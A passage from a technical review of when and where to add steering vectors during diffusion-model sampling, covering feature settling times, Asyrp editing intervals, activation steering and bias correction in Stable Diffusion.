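| 600 | 1.61 | 95% | 92% | −6.8 |
| 500 | 2.80 | 99.7% | 99.6% | −4.4 |
| 400 | 4.42 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | −1.2 |
| 300 | 6.30 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | +2.6 |

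The group is mostly settled between t = 800 and t = 500. At t = 400, fresh noise would change it in fewer than one run in 100,000, yet the intervention still moves the result past the midpoint to B's side. That result, −1.2, is almost nine standard deviations from B's centre. The equivalent in an image model would be a picture that has some features of B but doesn't look like a normal example of it. At t = 800, the intervention gives −9.2, which is an ordinary member of B.

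The timing depends on how far apart the groups are. With centres at ±20, the table's 92 percent would be reached at about t = 705 instead of t = 600. Large differences between pictures therefore settle before small ones. Li and Chen proved a general version of this for mixtures of many groups. In their result, the edges of a window depend on the logarithm of the distances between group centres.

Another simulation used four groups centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Moderate noise mixed only groups on the same side, and much more noise mixed all four. Sampling reverses this process, so it settles the side first and the exact group later. In images, the side might be "cat or dog" and the group "brown cat or white cat".

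The theorems assume perfect noise estimates and clearly separate groups. Li and Chen note that their results don't cover a feature such as colour, where orange is closer to red than to purple. Smiles and age also vary by degree, so they may settle more gradually.

Li and Chen then noised and denoised images in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used CLIP to label the results. For 250 pictures of cars and a schedule of 500 timesteps, the share that kept their background fell by 25 percent between t = 480 and t = 490. Agreement on the car's size fell by 15 percent between t = 470 and t = 490. Colour changed less sharply and at lower noise, between t = 450 and t = 470. Background and size therefore settled slightly before colour in that experiment.

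For 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, noised on a scale of 100 timesteps, agreement on gender fell from over 80 percent at t = 80 to roughly 50 percent at t = 84, which is about chance for two labels. This window is much narrower than in the example with single numbers, and it comes early, with gender already mostly settled a fifth of the way into sampling.

### Reading the class before it is settled

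Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, trained linear classifiers on two sets of activations from a U-Net for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The first set came from running the U-Net on real photographs with added noise, and each activation was labeled with the photograph's class. The second came from generating new images with a deterministic sampler, and each activation was labeled with the class of the final image.

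At high noise, the classifiers did little better than chance on the noised photographs, but they could already predict the final class of the generated images to some extent. At low noise, accuracy on the noised photographs rose above 80 percent.

The example with groups A and B suggests why the two sets differ. A deterministic sampler sends every positive x_t to A and every negative one to B, so the sign of x_t predicts the final group perfectly, even at t = 900. But the noise mostly determines the sign at that level, so only 57 percent of the numbers that started in A are positive.

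Even if a classifier can predict the outcome at high noise, the outcome may not be settled. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the whole picture, so any feature of the picture can in principle be predicted at t = T. Fresh noise or a vector added to the activations could still change the picture.

### When an intervention can still change the result

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025) measured what can still change during sampling. They added a concept to the prompt partway through and used a vision-language model to check whether the concept appeared in the image. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context.

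Style, weather, season and time of day had to be added to the prompt early in denoising. Age and gender could be added around the middle, and accessories later still. On a scale from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, accessories appeared half the time when the prompt changed at 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and at 0.41 in SDXL. For a 70 percent success rate, the prompt had to change earlier, at 0.58 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and at 0.53 in SDXL.

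The timing also depended on context. Medical scrubs had to be added to the prompt earlier for a person in a street than for a person in a hospital. A timestep that works for a concept in one picture may therefore be too late in a picture where the concept is unusual.

Results for gender in Stable Diffusion 2.1 show that a feature can still be changed after it has mostly settled. In the portraits Li and Chen studied, gender was mostly settled by about 0.8 on the same scale, but Görgün and colleagues could still change it around the middle of the run. The two studies used different pictures and labelling methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The two-group example also leads us to expect that gender can be changed after it settles, because a prompt pushes consistently towards one outcome while fresh noise pushes in random directions.

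*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several tests on one model, DiT-XL. This model is a transformer that generates images from ImageNet class labels, so the exact times may not apply to U-Nets. In the paper, time runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (image).

| Test | What it measures | Where the effect was largest |
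|---|---|---|
| Noise an image, then denoise it without the label | When the class is settled | Threshold near 0.5 |
| Supply the label only during a window 0.1 long | When the class is changeable | Windows starting near 0.4 |
| Compare the estimates with and without the label | How strongly the label affects one estimate | Near 0.2 |

The label changed the model's estimates most at 0.2, long after the class had normally settled. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as unnecessary work by the model. A large change in one estimate does not necessarily produce a large change in the finished picture. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, for instance, the same Δε changes P_t almost five times as much at t = 500 as at t = 200. A researcher who picks the timestep where a vector changes the network's output most could therefore pick one that is too late.

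They also allowed the transformer full attention only during a window. Outside it, each part of the image could take in information mainly from nearby parts. The results were best with the window centred near 0.4, which suggests that the model can rely more on local texture outside that window, including in the late steps.

In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, also a transformer, both the settling threshold and the largest effect of the prompt on the estimates were close to 1. So the same fraction of the run can correspond to very different stages in two models.

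### How the bottleneck's response changes

A vector's effect also depends on how the network processes it at that timestep. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied this through the Jacobian

J = ∂h_t / ∂x_t

which describes how small changes to the noisy image change the bottleneck activation. (Haas and colleagues used the Jacobian of the next part of the network, from the bottleneck to the noise estimate.) Its leading right singular vectors are the changes to x_t that move h_t the most, and the matching left singular vectors are the directions in which h_t then moves.

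The changes to x_t that most affected the bottleneck contained a larger share of low frequencies at t = T, and the share of high frequencies grew as t decreased. This agrees with the estimate of which frequencies rise above the noise, but it measures which patterns the encoder is most sensitive to. It doesn't directly show what is readable, settled or changeable.

Park and colleagues separately tested what could still change by moving x_t along one of these directions at a single timestep and then sampling normally. In their example images, edits at T changed age or species, while edits at 0.6T changed details such as expression or the colour of a nose.

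They also compared the leading h-space directions of different images by measuring the angles between the spaces spanned by each image's top directions, for example the top 50. These spaces were most similar at t = T and became less similar as sampling went on. An editing direction transferred from one image to another gave consistent results at T but worked poorly at 0.6T. A fixed steering vector could face the same problem at low t, where each image has its own set of directions to which the bottleneck responds strongly.

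For Stable Diffusion, Park and colleagues computed these spaces with 50 captions as prompts. Similar captions gave similar spaces. The distances between the spaces for different prompts stayed large until about 0.7T and then shrank, so at lower noise the prompt had less influence on which directions mattered at the bottleneck. They take this to mean that generation depends less on the text in later steps. The prompt still has some influence then, since Görgün and colleagues could add accessories well after 0.7T by changing the prompt. The text also enters the U-Net through cross-attention in the decoder, which J leaves out.

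How much the directions change between timesteps depends on the training images. Park and colleagues found that the spaces stayed more alike across timesteps in a model trained on celebrity faces than in one trained on ImageNet. This may be why Kwon and colleagues found similar offsets for a face attribute across timesteps.

Even on the varied images of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that class directions from low noise aligned fairly well with those from intermediate noise but poorly with those from high noise. Directions they learned at noise-to-picture ratios from 0.6 to 2 (timesteps of about 170 to 400 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues) steered generation well, while those learned at a ratio of 5 (timestep of about 565) worked less well. One vector can therefore serve many timesteps, but a vector learned from nearly clean photographs may point the wrong way at the start of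 sampling, when the class is easiest to change.

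## Choosing the steps, the vector and the strength

Adding a vector during sampling requires choosing which steps receive it, whether they all receive the same one, and how large it is. These choices affect one another, because with a longer editing interval or more sampling steps, the same vector is added more times. Kwon and colleagues worked out rules for all three with Asyrp. Later methods steer at other steps, sometimes because they change a different aspect of the image and sometimes because their vectors were learned at a different noise level.

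### The editing interval

Kwon and colleagues edit from the start of sampling down to a timestep t_edit. To choose it, they run the unedited model and measure the LPIPS distance between the original image x and the predicted clean image P_t. This distance falls as denoising proceeds. At a distance of 0.33, P_t had nearly all the visible attributes of the original. Ending the edits there gave the shortest editing interval that still changed the image enough.

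Some edits need a longer interval. The threshold therefore falls with d, the cosine distance between the CLIP vectors of the two texts that define the edit:

LPIPS(x, P_t) = 0.33 − 0.33d at t = t_edit

"Face" and "smiling face" have a CLIP similarity of 0.899, so d is 0.101 and the threshold is about 0.30. The face model reaches that distance at t_edit = 513. "Photo" and "self-portrait by Frida Kahlo" have a similarity of 0.443, so d is 0.557, the threshold is about 0.15 and t_edit is 321. A run of 1,000 steps adds the smile offset at 487 of them and the Kahlo offset at 679.

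| Images | Edit | CLIP similarity of the texts | t_edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face photographs | Young | 0.905 | 515 |
| Face photographs | Smiling | 0.899 | 513 |
| Face photographs | Curly hair | 0.835 | 499 |
| Face photographs | Pixar character | 0.667 | 446 |
| Face photographs | Frida Kahlo self-portrait | 0.443 | 321 |
| Painted portraits | Smiling | 0.908 | 320 |
| Dogs | Happy | 0.883 | 430 |
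| Dogs | Yorkshire terrier | 0.690 | 302 |
| Churches | Gothic | 0.912 | 371 |
| Churches | Factory | 0.702 | 301 |

The model and its training images matter as much as the attribute. A smile has almost the same text distance in photographs and in painted portraits, but t_edit is 513 for the photographs and 320 for the portraits. The formula makes little difference among ordinary face attributes. From "young" to "curly hair", t_edit varies by 16 timesteps, which is less than one step in a 40-step run.

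The formula also doesn't account for when the network forms an attribute, because the distance between two texts indicates only how much has to change. "Tanned" and "disgusted" get nearly the same t_edit values, 512 and 511, although skin colour probably forms earlier than expression.

When Kwon and colleagues made the interval too short, the smile was too weak, and when they made it too long, the image degraded and changed in ways unrelated to smiling. For targets outside the training data, such as Pixar characters, they argue that a short interval leaves the result too close to an ordinary face. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 on three attributes and considered 0.33 a good limit.

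This evidence consists of example images, and it confounds the length of the interval with the strength of the edit, because each extra step adds another offset. A short interval with a larger γ might also have produced a good smile.

### Fresh noise in the last steps

After t_edit, the sampler takes ordinary deterministic steps until timestep t_boost. From there down to 0, it uses the stochastic variant with η = 1, which adds new noise at every step. Kwon and colleagues call this quality boosting. They noticed slight noise in DDIM images even without an edit, and they cite earlier work in which randomness improved image quality. Adding noise probably helps because the network then treats leftover errors as part of the noise and can remove them in later steps.

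t_boost is the timestep where the LPIPS distance between the original image and the noisy image x_t, rather than P_t, is 1.2. This gives 167 for photographs of faces and for dogs, 180 for painted portraits, 221 for bedrooms and 293 for churches.

At t = 167, about three quarters of the variance already comes from the picture, so fresh noise should change little except fine texture. For churches, the fresh noise begins at t = 293, before the clean-up stage of Choi and colleagues (t = 260 to 0), so it can alter content more. It also begins almost immediately after the factory edit ends at t = 301. In example images, the exact threshold made little difference unless it was very large.

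### One vector for each step or one for all

Kwon and colleagues normally use their small network to compute a new offset for every image at every step. They compared this with two simpler choices. The first is the average over 20 images mentioned earlier, computed separately for each timestep. The second also averages over the timesteps, which leaves a single vector for the whole editing interval. A smile edit in a 40-step run changes about 20 steps, so the separate averages contain about 655,000 numbers in total, compared with 32,768 for the shared vector.

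For ordinary face attributes, all three gave almost identical images, and the results for churches were also very similar. The shared vector sometimes caused slight differences, for example in the hair. Kwon and colleagues kept the per-image offsets mainly to avoid unexpected differences in edits that go outside the training data.

They also found that the distance between the per-step offsets and the shared vector grew as sampling went on. This could explain why the unusual targets cause more trouble, because their longer editing intervals include more of the steps where the shared vector fits badly. But the distance depends on length as well as direction. If an offset is twice as long as the shared vector but points the same way, the distance is still large, yet using a different γ at each step would be enough to correct the mismatch.

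Haas and colleagues found something similar with their Jacobian directions, which produce visibly different edits depending on the timestep they come from.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple model of how a direction might change with the noise level. Suppose two classes form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance Σ, and their centres differ by δ. After noising, the direction that best separates them is proportional to

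(Σ + r_t² I)⁻¹ δ

where r_t is again the ratio of noise to picture and I is the identity matrix. Now suppose the classes differ by the same amount in two features, but the coarse feature has variance 4 within each class and the fine one has variance 0.25. The table gives the weight of each feature in the best direction, and the angle between that direction and the one at r_t = 0.2.

| r_t | Timestep | Coarse feature | Fine feature | Angle |
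|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 60 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 0° |
| 1 | about 260 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 10° |
| 2 | about 400 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 24° |
| 5 | about 565 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 37° |

At low noise, the fine feature is a much better clue to the class because it varies so little within each class, but at high noise this advantage almost disappears. A vector from t = 60 is therefore still nearly right at t = 260 but clearly off at t = 565. If both features had the same variance, the direction would never change. The model describes the data, and Wang and colleagues only suggest that bottleneck-like activations behave the same way, though the model does fit their measurements of how well directions from different noise levels align.

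### Strength and the number of steps

When Kwon and colleagues use offsets from a 40-step run in a 1,000-step run, they multiply each one by 40/1,000, or 0.04, which keeps the sum about the same. If each offset in the 40-step run has length 1, the offsets for a smile, applied at about 20 steps, add up to about 20. In the 1,000-step run, 487 offsets of length 0.04 add up to about 19.5. Without the scaling, they would add up to 487, about 25 times too much. With it, the attribute changed similarly in both runs, and the 1,000-step images were of higher quality.

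This rule is specific to Asyrp. Under symmetric injection, the total effect of a constant Δε doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the factor of 0.04 would make the edit about 25 times too weak. The old γ is a better starting point in that case.

Both cases require a few test images, because the decoder isn't linear and the network responds to the edit more often when the steps are shorter. Changing the interval also changes the total. Moving t_edit from 513 to 321 increases the number of edited steps by 39 percent at the same γ.

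Another option is to tie the strength to the activation. Wang and colleagues use

h + w‖h‖v

where v has length 1. With w = 0.1, the added vector is always a tenth as long as the activation, even if the activations grow or shrink during sampling. Their settings are much larger than that. For CIFAR-10 they use w = 1, so the vector is as long as the activation itself. If the two are perpendicular, the result is 41 percent longer than the original activation, far beyond the small changes for which adding and rotating are nearly equivalent.

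They then amplify the effect by comparing the predicted clean image with the vector and without it, and multiplying the difference by a factor s:

P_t(new) = P_t(original) + s · (P_t(steered) − P_t(original))

For CIFAR-10, s is 2, and for ImageNet it ranges from 4 to 12. The method recomputes the noise estimate from the new P_t, so the edit enters both parts of the DDIM step and the injection is symmetric. Each steered step still takes two passes because the amplification needs both predictions.

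Distilled models, which need only one or a few steps, are harder to edit this way. The scaling rule for Asyrp would multiply a 40-step offset by 10 for a four-step model and by 40 for a one-step model. An offset that large could easily take the activations outside the range the decoder can handle. A one-step model also has no editing interval to choose, and D_t is zero, so symmetric and asymmetric injection give the same image.

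*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) cites earlier work that trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled model, run with one step. The features were highly interpretable, so one-step models seem to contain usable directions. But the result doesn't show how to convert a strength from the original model. Distillation also changes the weights, so a vector from the original model may not work in the distilled one.

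### Editing at a single step

An edit can be made at a single timestep. In *Boundary Guided Learning-Free Semantic Control with Diffusion Models*, Zhu et al. (2023) tested a method called BoundaryDiffusion, which edits only at what they call the mixing step. They tested it on faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, at resolutions of 64 and 256 pixels.

The method starts with about 100 images whose attributes are known and inverts them up to the mixing step. It then fits a linear classifier, which takes about a second, to find the boundary between images with and without the attribute. To edit a new image, it moves the image across the boundary at the mixing step and finishes with stochastic sampling.

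The mixing step is roughly where a noised image becomes hard to distinguish from pure noise. *TAIGen* (2025), a method for generating adversarial images, locates such a step where the length of the noisy image, treated as a vector, changes by 4 units. Gaussian noise with variance 1 in d dimensions has a length very close to √d, which is about 443 for a 256×256 colour image. A noisy image that still contains some of the picture is slightly shorter, because pixel values typically vary less than the noise. If the change means 4 units below the length of pure noise, and the pixel values have an average square of 0.25, the step falls at about t = 600 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

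*CASL*, which uses BoundaryDiffusion as a baseline, edits at t = 500 in a run of 40 steps. The published boundaries come in pairs, one for the U-Net's activations h_t and one for the noisy image x_t. Moving x_t as well as h_t makes sense when the edit is made at only one step. If the vector changed only h_t for one symmetric step at t = 500, the noisy image would move about an eighth of the way towards the edited prediction, and the vector would not be added at the next step. A change to x_t stays in the image, and the encoder passes it on to both the bottleneck and the skip connections.

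The disadvantage is that one edit has to be large enough to survive all the remaining steps, which can also amplify it. In the Gaussian model described earlier, a shift at t = 500 grows by a factor of 1.8 if the training images have variance 4 in that direction. In an earlier paper, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), Park and colleagues shifted x_t at T, 0.75T or 0.5T. They warn that the amplified shift can cause artifacts in the finished image, so they normalise the image after the edit. Normalising x_t directly is difficult because it mixes signal and noise, so they use the formula that separates the two. With repeated small edits, the network can respond after each one, but this takes more computation.

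### Layout early and style in the middle

Tinaz and colleagues tested how the same kind of intervention works at different stages of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected activations from 200,000 prompts near the start, middle and end of 50-step runs. For each stage, they trained separate sparse autoencoders for the bottleneck and for one block on either side of it, so an intervention can use features learned from the stage where it is applied.

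To name the features, they generated images, marked the objects in them with vision models, and checked which features were active where each object appeared. With these labels, they could predict the rough layout of the final image from activations at the first denoising step, when P_t showed nothing recognisable.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the features cause the layout, so Tinaz and colleagues also changed them. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they wanted the apples only in the bottom right quadrant. Each feature c has a vector f_c, and they edited what a block adds to the U-Net's activations, Δ, at every position:

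- inside the quadrant, Δ + β Σ f_c
- everywhere else, Δ − Σ f_c

The sum runs over the features for "apple". This is activation addition with a different vector in different parts of the picture. To change the style, the method adds the same feature vector at every position. One value of β didn't suit all objects, so the method scales β at each position by the size of the sparse autoencoder's output there.

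Tinaz and colleagues present the formula as equivalent to setting the apple features to β inside the quadrant and to zero outside, but it isn't exactly equivalent. Removing a feature would require subtracting f_c multiplied by the feature's current value, while the formula subtracts f_c once, whatever that value is. Where the feature was already inactive, the formula pushes the activation away from "apple" instead of leaving it unchanged. This may help keep apples out, but it is a stronger intervention than switching the feature off.

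Interventions early in denoising could control the layout. By the middle, the layout was fixed, but interventions could still change the style. Near the end, they changed only small details of texture.

The result for style seems to conflict with what Görgün and colleagues found, since they had to add a style to the prompt early for it to appear. Strength may explain part of the difference, because a vector added at every position can have a stronger effect than a few extra words in a prompt. The studies also had different aims. Görgün and colleagues looked for the latest point at which a new prompt still worked, while Tinaz and colleagues favor the middle of the run because the layout no longer changes by then.

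### Vectors learned from noised photographs

Wang and colleagues' method, Noise-Aligned RFM Steering, uses two different signals to handle the changing noise level. It steers models that take no prompt towards a class of images, such as hamsters, for which the user has labelled examples.

At high noise, the method corrects P_t and leaves the activations unchanged. It uses the average and principal components of the example images to calculate a simple prediction of the clean image, in which a component with variance ν keeps the fraction ν/(ν + r_t²) of its value. At r_t = 5, a component with variance 100 keeps 80 percent and a component with variance 1 keeps 4 percent, so only coarse structure remains. The method makes one such prediction from the target class and one from all the training images, then adds a multiple of the difference to P_t.

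At lower noise it adds an activation vector, which it learns with a recursive feature machine (RFM):

1. Add a little noise to labelled photographs, run the U-Net once on each, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Train a classifier to separate the target class from the rest.
3. At each example, calculate which change in the activation would raise the classifier's score fastest.
4. Change the measure of distance between activations so that these directions count for more, and train the classifier again.
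5. After five rounds, combine the most important directions into one vector.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured the share of images that an independent classifier assigned to the intended class. The high-noise correction alone reached 62 percent, or 80 percent at a higher strength that made the images worse. The activation vector alone reached 94.8 percent, with an FID of 40.3. Adding the correction to the vector raised the share only to 96.6 percent, with an FID of 41.4.

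They also tested the vector alone at different steps of a 100-step run. Guessing would give 10 percent.

| Steps that receive the vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 94.3% |
| First 10 | 9.5% |
| First 50 | 24.2% |
| Last 50 | 90.2% |
| Last 30 | 75.6% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 3 | 13.4% |

The comparison between the first and last 50 steps is the most informative, because both halves receive the vector equally often. Steering in the first half worked much worse, even though a constant Δε should move the image far more there, since r_t falls from about 157 to 3.4 in the first half and only from 3.4 to zero in the second. The most likely reason is that a vector learned at about t = 60 points in the wrong direction at high noise. The test didn't include a vector learned from the activations of early sampling steps, so it doesn't show that early steering is ineffective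 in general.

Image size probably helps explain why the last 50 steps can still choose the class, even though content is supposed to form earlier. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so there are fewer pixels over which to average out the noise. By the estimate used earlier, patterns of up to six cycles stand out from the noise at t = 500 in a 256-pixel image. In a 32-pixel image, the limit is about one cycle, so much more is still undecided halfway through the run.

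For 256-pixel ImageNet pictures, Wang and colleagues start adding the vector much earlier, at about t = 820 or 930 depending on the class, and continue to the end, so "intermediate and late" covers most of the run. The method reached 75.8 percent on four ImageNet classes, compared with 59.8 percent for TFG, which computes gradients through a classifier at every step. It took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 79.7 for TFG, after 25 minutes of preparation. Wang and colleagues used different strengths and windows for each class, so a new class will probably need some tuning.

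Image quality didn't always improve. On celebrity faces, the method reached 96.0 percent for combinations of gender and age, compared with 75.2 percent for TFG with one correction round per step, but its pictures were farther from real ones on a score based on image features.

The choice of layer also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the vector reached 97.9 percent in the last encoder block before the bottleneck, 95.4 percent in a decoder block and only 47.4 percent at the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues suggest that unedited skip features dilute a bottleneck edit, whereas an encoder edit reaches the decoder through both the bottleneck and the skip connections. They also point out that this small model's bottleneck is only 4×4. For celebrity faces, where the bottleneck is 8×8, they did steer at the bottleneck, so the CIFAR-10 result is not a general argument against editing h-space.

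### Matching the steps to the attribute

Layout has to change early, because later steps fill in an existing composition. Expression and age can still be changed later, and Kwon and colleagues edit them from the start of denoising to about the middle. For a Frida Kahlo portrait, they start at the same point but continue for longer, so their edit includes the steps where Tinaz and colleagues could change style without moving anything in the image. Skipping the early steps may be better for a user who wants to keep the composition.

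An attribute such as background blur could presumably wait longer still. Wang and colleagues learned a vector for it from about 1,200 photographs with sharp or blurred backgrounds and added it throughout a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5. In 100 images, background sharpness fell by 27.6 percent, and the main subject often remained recognisable. They didn't test whether the last steps alone would have been enough. (Wu and Summa do restrict their steering towards the later steps.)

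The best time to apply a vector depends on the noise level of its training activations as well as on the attribute. Object class is a coarse property, yet the CIFAR-10 vector works best in the second half of the run because its training activations came from nearly clean photographs. A vector for an early edit should come from activations at high noise. Photographs with that much noise carry too little information about the class, so the examples have to come from the model's own sampling runs, which takes longer.

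To find the best interval for a new vector, a user can move a window of fixed length along the run and compare the images. With Asyrp, the sum of the offsets stays constant if the number of edited steps and γ do. Under symmetric injection, the same Δε moves the image by different amounts in different windows, so a fair comparison requires a separate range of strengths for each window.

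## Where to add the vector in Stable Diffusion and SDXL

In the face models, Kwon and colleagues produced their best smile edits by changing the bottleneck. This may not carry over to Stable Diffusion, because the prompt enters the network at many layers and because Schaerf and colleagues found that swapping the bottleneck activations of two images had almost no visible effect.

Most of the evidence comes from work on social bias. A prompt such as "a face of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age or race, and Stable Diffusion's images over-represent some groups. Counting the images of each group shows whether a vector changes this imbalance.

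### Measuring the balance

The usual score is the fairness discrepancy (FD). A classifier looks at each generated person, and

FD = ‖p̄ − ȳ‖

where p̄ is the target distribution, normally equal shares, and ȳ is the classifier's average output. Zero means perfect balance. With two classes, FD is √2 times the distance of either share from one half, so a 90:10 split scores 0.57 and the maximum is 0.71. The maximum is 0.82 with three classes and 0.87 with four, which makes scores for gender, age and race only roughly comparable.

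The score has two weaknesses. Because ȳ averages probabilities, a face the classifier can't place counts as half male and half female, and a set of only such faces would score a perfect zero. Equal shares are also an odd target for age. The classes are under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over, so a perfect score for "doctor" requires a third of the doctors to be under 20.

These studies also report CLIP-I, the CLIP similarity between each image before and after the correction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* that a method that changes little gets a high CLIP-I. The score is therefore informative only alongside the fairness discrepancy.

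### Correcting bias at the bottleneck

In the simplest method, Li and colleagues learn one bottleneck vector for each group from generated images and add a randomly chosen one.

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, correct a whole batch of images at once. They train a linear classifier on the bottleneck activations at each timestep. During sampling, the classifier estimates the shares of men and women in the batch, and a loss L measures how far these are from the target. Every activation then moves down the gradient of that loss:

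h_t → h_t − γ ∂L/∂h_t

This looks unlike adding a fixed vector, but with a linear classifier and two classes it nearly is. Working out the gradient gives an offset of

c · p(1 − p) · w

for each image. Here p is the classifier's probability that the image shows a man, and w is the difference between the weights for the two classes. The factor c is the same for the whole batch and falls to zero when the batch matches the target. All images therefore move along the same direction w, by different amounts. An image with p = 0.5 gets 25 times the push of an image with p = 0.99, so the method mostly converts faces that were already ambiguous. Parihar and colleagues found that forcing a clearly female face to become male tended to distort it.

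On the face model, distribution guidance reduced FD from 0.178 to 0.049 for gender and from 0.251 to 0.014 for glasses. The fixed offset of Kwon and colleagues reduced FD for gender further, to 0.001, though Parihar and colleagues saw artifacts in its images. For glasses, it increased FD to 0.330. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, distribution guidance reduced the gender score for "doctor" from 0.355 to 0.015. Choosing a class for each image in advance did almost as well (0.021), so steering a whole batch seems to matter less there than on faces.

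A classifier trained on celebrity photographs didn't work in Stable Diffusion, so Parihar and colleagues had to train another on 10,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion. The method works best with about 100 images per batch. With two images per batch, FD for gender on the face model was 0.108.

Shi and colleagues edit sparse features instead of the whole activation. Their method, DiffLens, trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of the U-Net's middle block, which contains the bottleneck. For Stable Diffusion it has 5,120 features, of which at most 32 are active at a time. To find the features that matter for gender, they raise all of them together from a baseline to their actual values and add up the gradient of a gender classifier along the way. They keep the 30 features with the highest totals and multiply each one's value by β. If feature i has value s_i and vector f_i, the activation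 becomes

h + Σ (β − 1) s_i f_i

With β = 1.5, about the usual size for gender, this adds half of each feature's existing contribution. Only the change is added to the activation, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the image.

An experiment on the face model separates the benefit of the sparse features from that of the selection method. The unedited model has an FD of 0.226 and an FID of 33.38.

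| What they edited | How they chose it | FD | FID | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Highest values | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.806 |
| Sparse features | Highest values | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.939 |
| Raw activations | Classifier gradient | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.860 |
| Sparse features | Classifier gradient | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.948 |

The gradient is used to identify the units that change gender, and working with sparse features leaves the rest of the picture intact. An FD of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks because the same external classifier labelled the training images and scored the results.

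The selected features include short hair, a moustache and a face turned to the side, so balancing the sexes this way can reinforce a stereotype of what a man looks like. Neither FD nor CLIP-I would measure this effect.

### Probing every layer

All of these methods use the bottleneck because the face models made it the obvious choice. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, search the network for a better place. Earlier searches gave a different prompt to one cross-attention layer at a time and checked whether the image changed, which finds the layers where text enters. Zaleska and colleagues wanted the layers where the model fills in something the text leaves out. Their method, called ICM (Implicit Choice-Modification), works as follows:

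1. Generate about 3,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", and store the activations of every attention layer at every timestep.
2. Let a CLIP-based classifier label each finished image, for example as a man or a woman.
3. Average each stored activation over all positions in the grid.
4. For each layer and timestep, train a linear probe to predict the label from the averaged activation.
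5. Keep the two to four layers where the probes are most accurate.
6. Scale each probe's weights to length 1 and use them as the steering vector for that layer and timestep.

During generation, the activation H at every position of a chosen layer becomes H + αs, where s is the steering vector and α its strength. Averaging over positions removes spatial information from s, so it can't specify where to add a beard, as a vector for aligned faces can, but it also doesn't depend on where the person is in the image. Training on ten random positions from each image gave an FD of 0.136 for gender, compared with 0.094 with averaging.

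The probes were most accurate near the middle of the network, and the layers chosen in Stable Diffusion 1.5 reflect this. They are the second decoder block and the third encoder block, which both work on a 16×16 grid.

| Direction | Self-attention layers in the middle block | In the second decoder block | In the third encoder block | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman or man | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
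| Young or old | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Asian | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Indian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Every ICM direction includes the middle block, so ICM mostly extends the bottleneck approach rather than replacing it. The second decoder block is a plausible addition because it receives the skip connections that carried layout in Schaerf and colleagues' experiments. Each of its attention layers comes after one of these connections joins, so a vector added there acts on features that already include the skip's contribution. A bottleneck vector can't do this in the same pass.

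Probes may do well near the middle partly because layers there have 1,280 channels, compared with 320 at the outer ends, which gives a probe more numbers to work with. A layer where gender is easy to read also isn't necessarily a good place to change it. Zaleska and colleagues tested this with example images. Steering the three best layers changed the attribute and kept the rest of the picture, while steering the three worst produced severe artifacts. They don't report a run that steers only the middle block with the same kind of vector, which would show how much the extra layers add.

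### When the steering starts

ICM starts steering at t = 15. Zaleska and colleagues count sampling steps from the noisy end, so the first 15 steps run without the vector and all later ones receive it. In a 50-step run, steering starts near t = 700 on the usual 1,000-timestep scale.

They wait because the probes are less accurate in the first steps and a later start keeps more of the original composition. Judging by the portraits Li and Chen studied, gender is probably mostly settled by t = 700. But a consistent push can still reverse it, as Görgün and colleagues did with new prompts.

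A separate vector for every timestep turned out to be unnecessary. One vector derived from five of the steps gave an FD of 0.08 for gender and a CLIP-I of 0.89, with about a tenth of the probing work. (The full set of probes takes 14 minutes, on a machine with 288 processor cores.)

### Self-attention and cross-attention

Each attention block in Stable Diffusion has a self-attention layer followed by a cross-attention layer. The probes were more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention. Zaleska and colleagues then steered the same blocks after one layer or the other, and the table gives the fairness discrepancy for each.

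| Where the vector goes | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| After cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| After self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

For gender, the scores correspond to splits of about 76:24 after cross-attention and 56:44 after self-attention. Image-quality scores were almost equal for gender, but for race, FID was worse after self-attention (129.51) than after cross-attention (120.28).

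The proposed explanation is that a prompt like "a photo of a person" doesn't specify gender, so cross-attention has no gender information to pass on. The person's gender must then come from the starting noise, which may favor long hair in one place and lipstick in another. Self-attention links distant positions, so it can combine these features into one consistent person.

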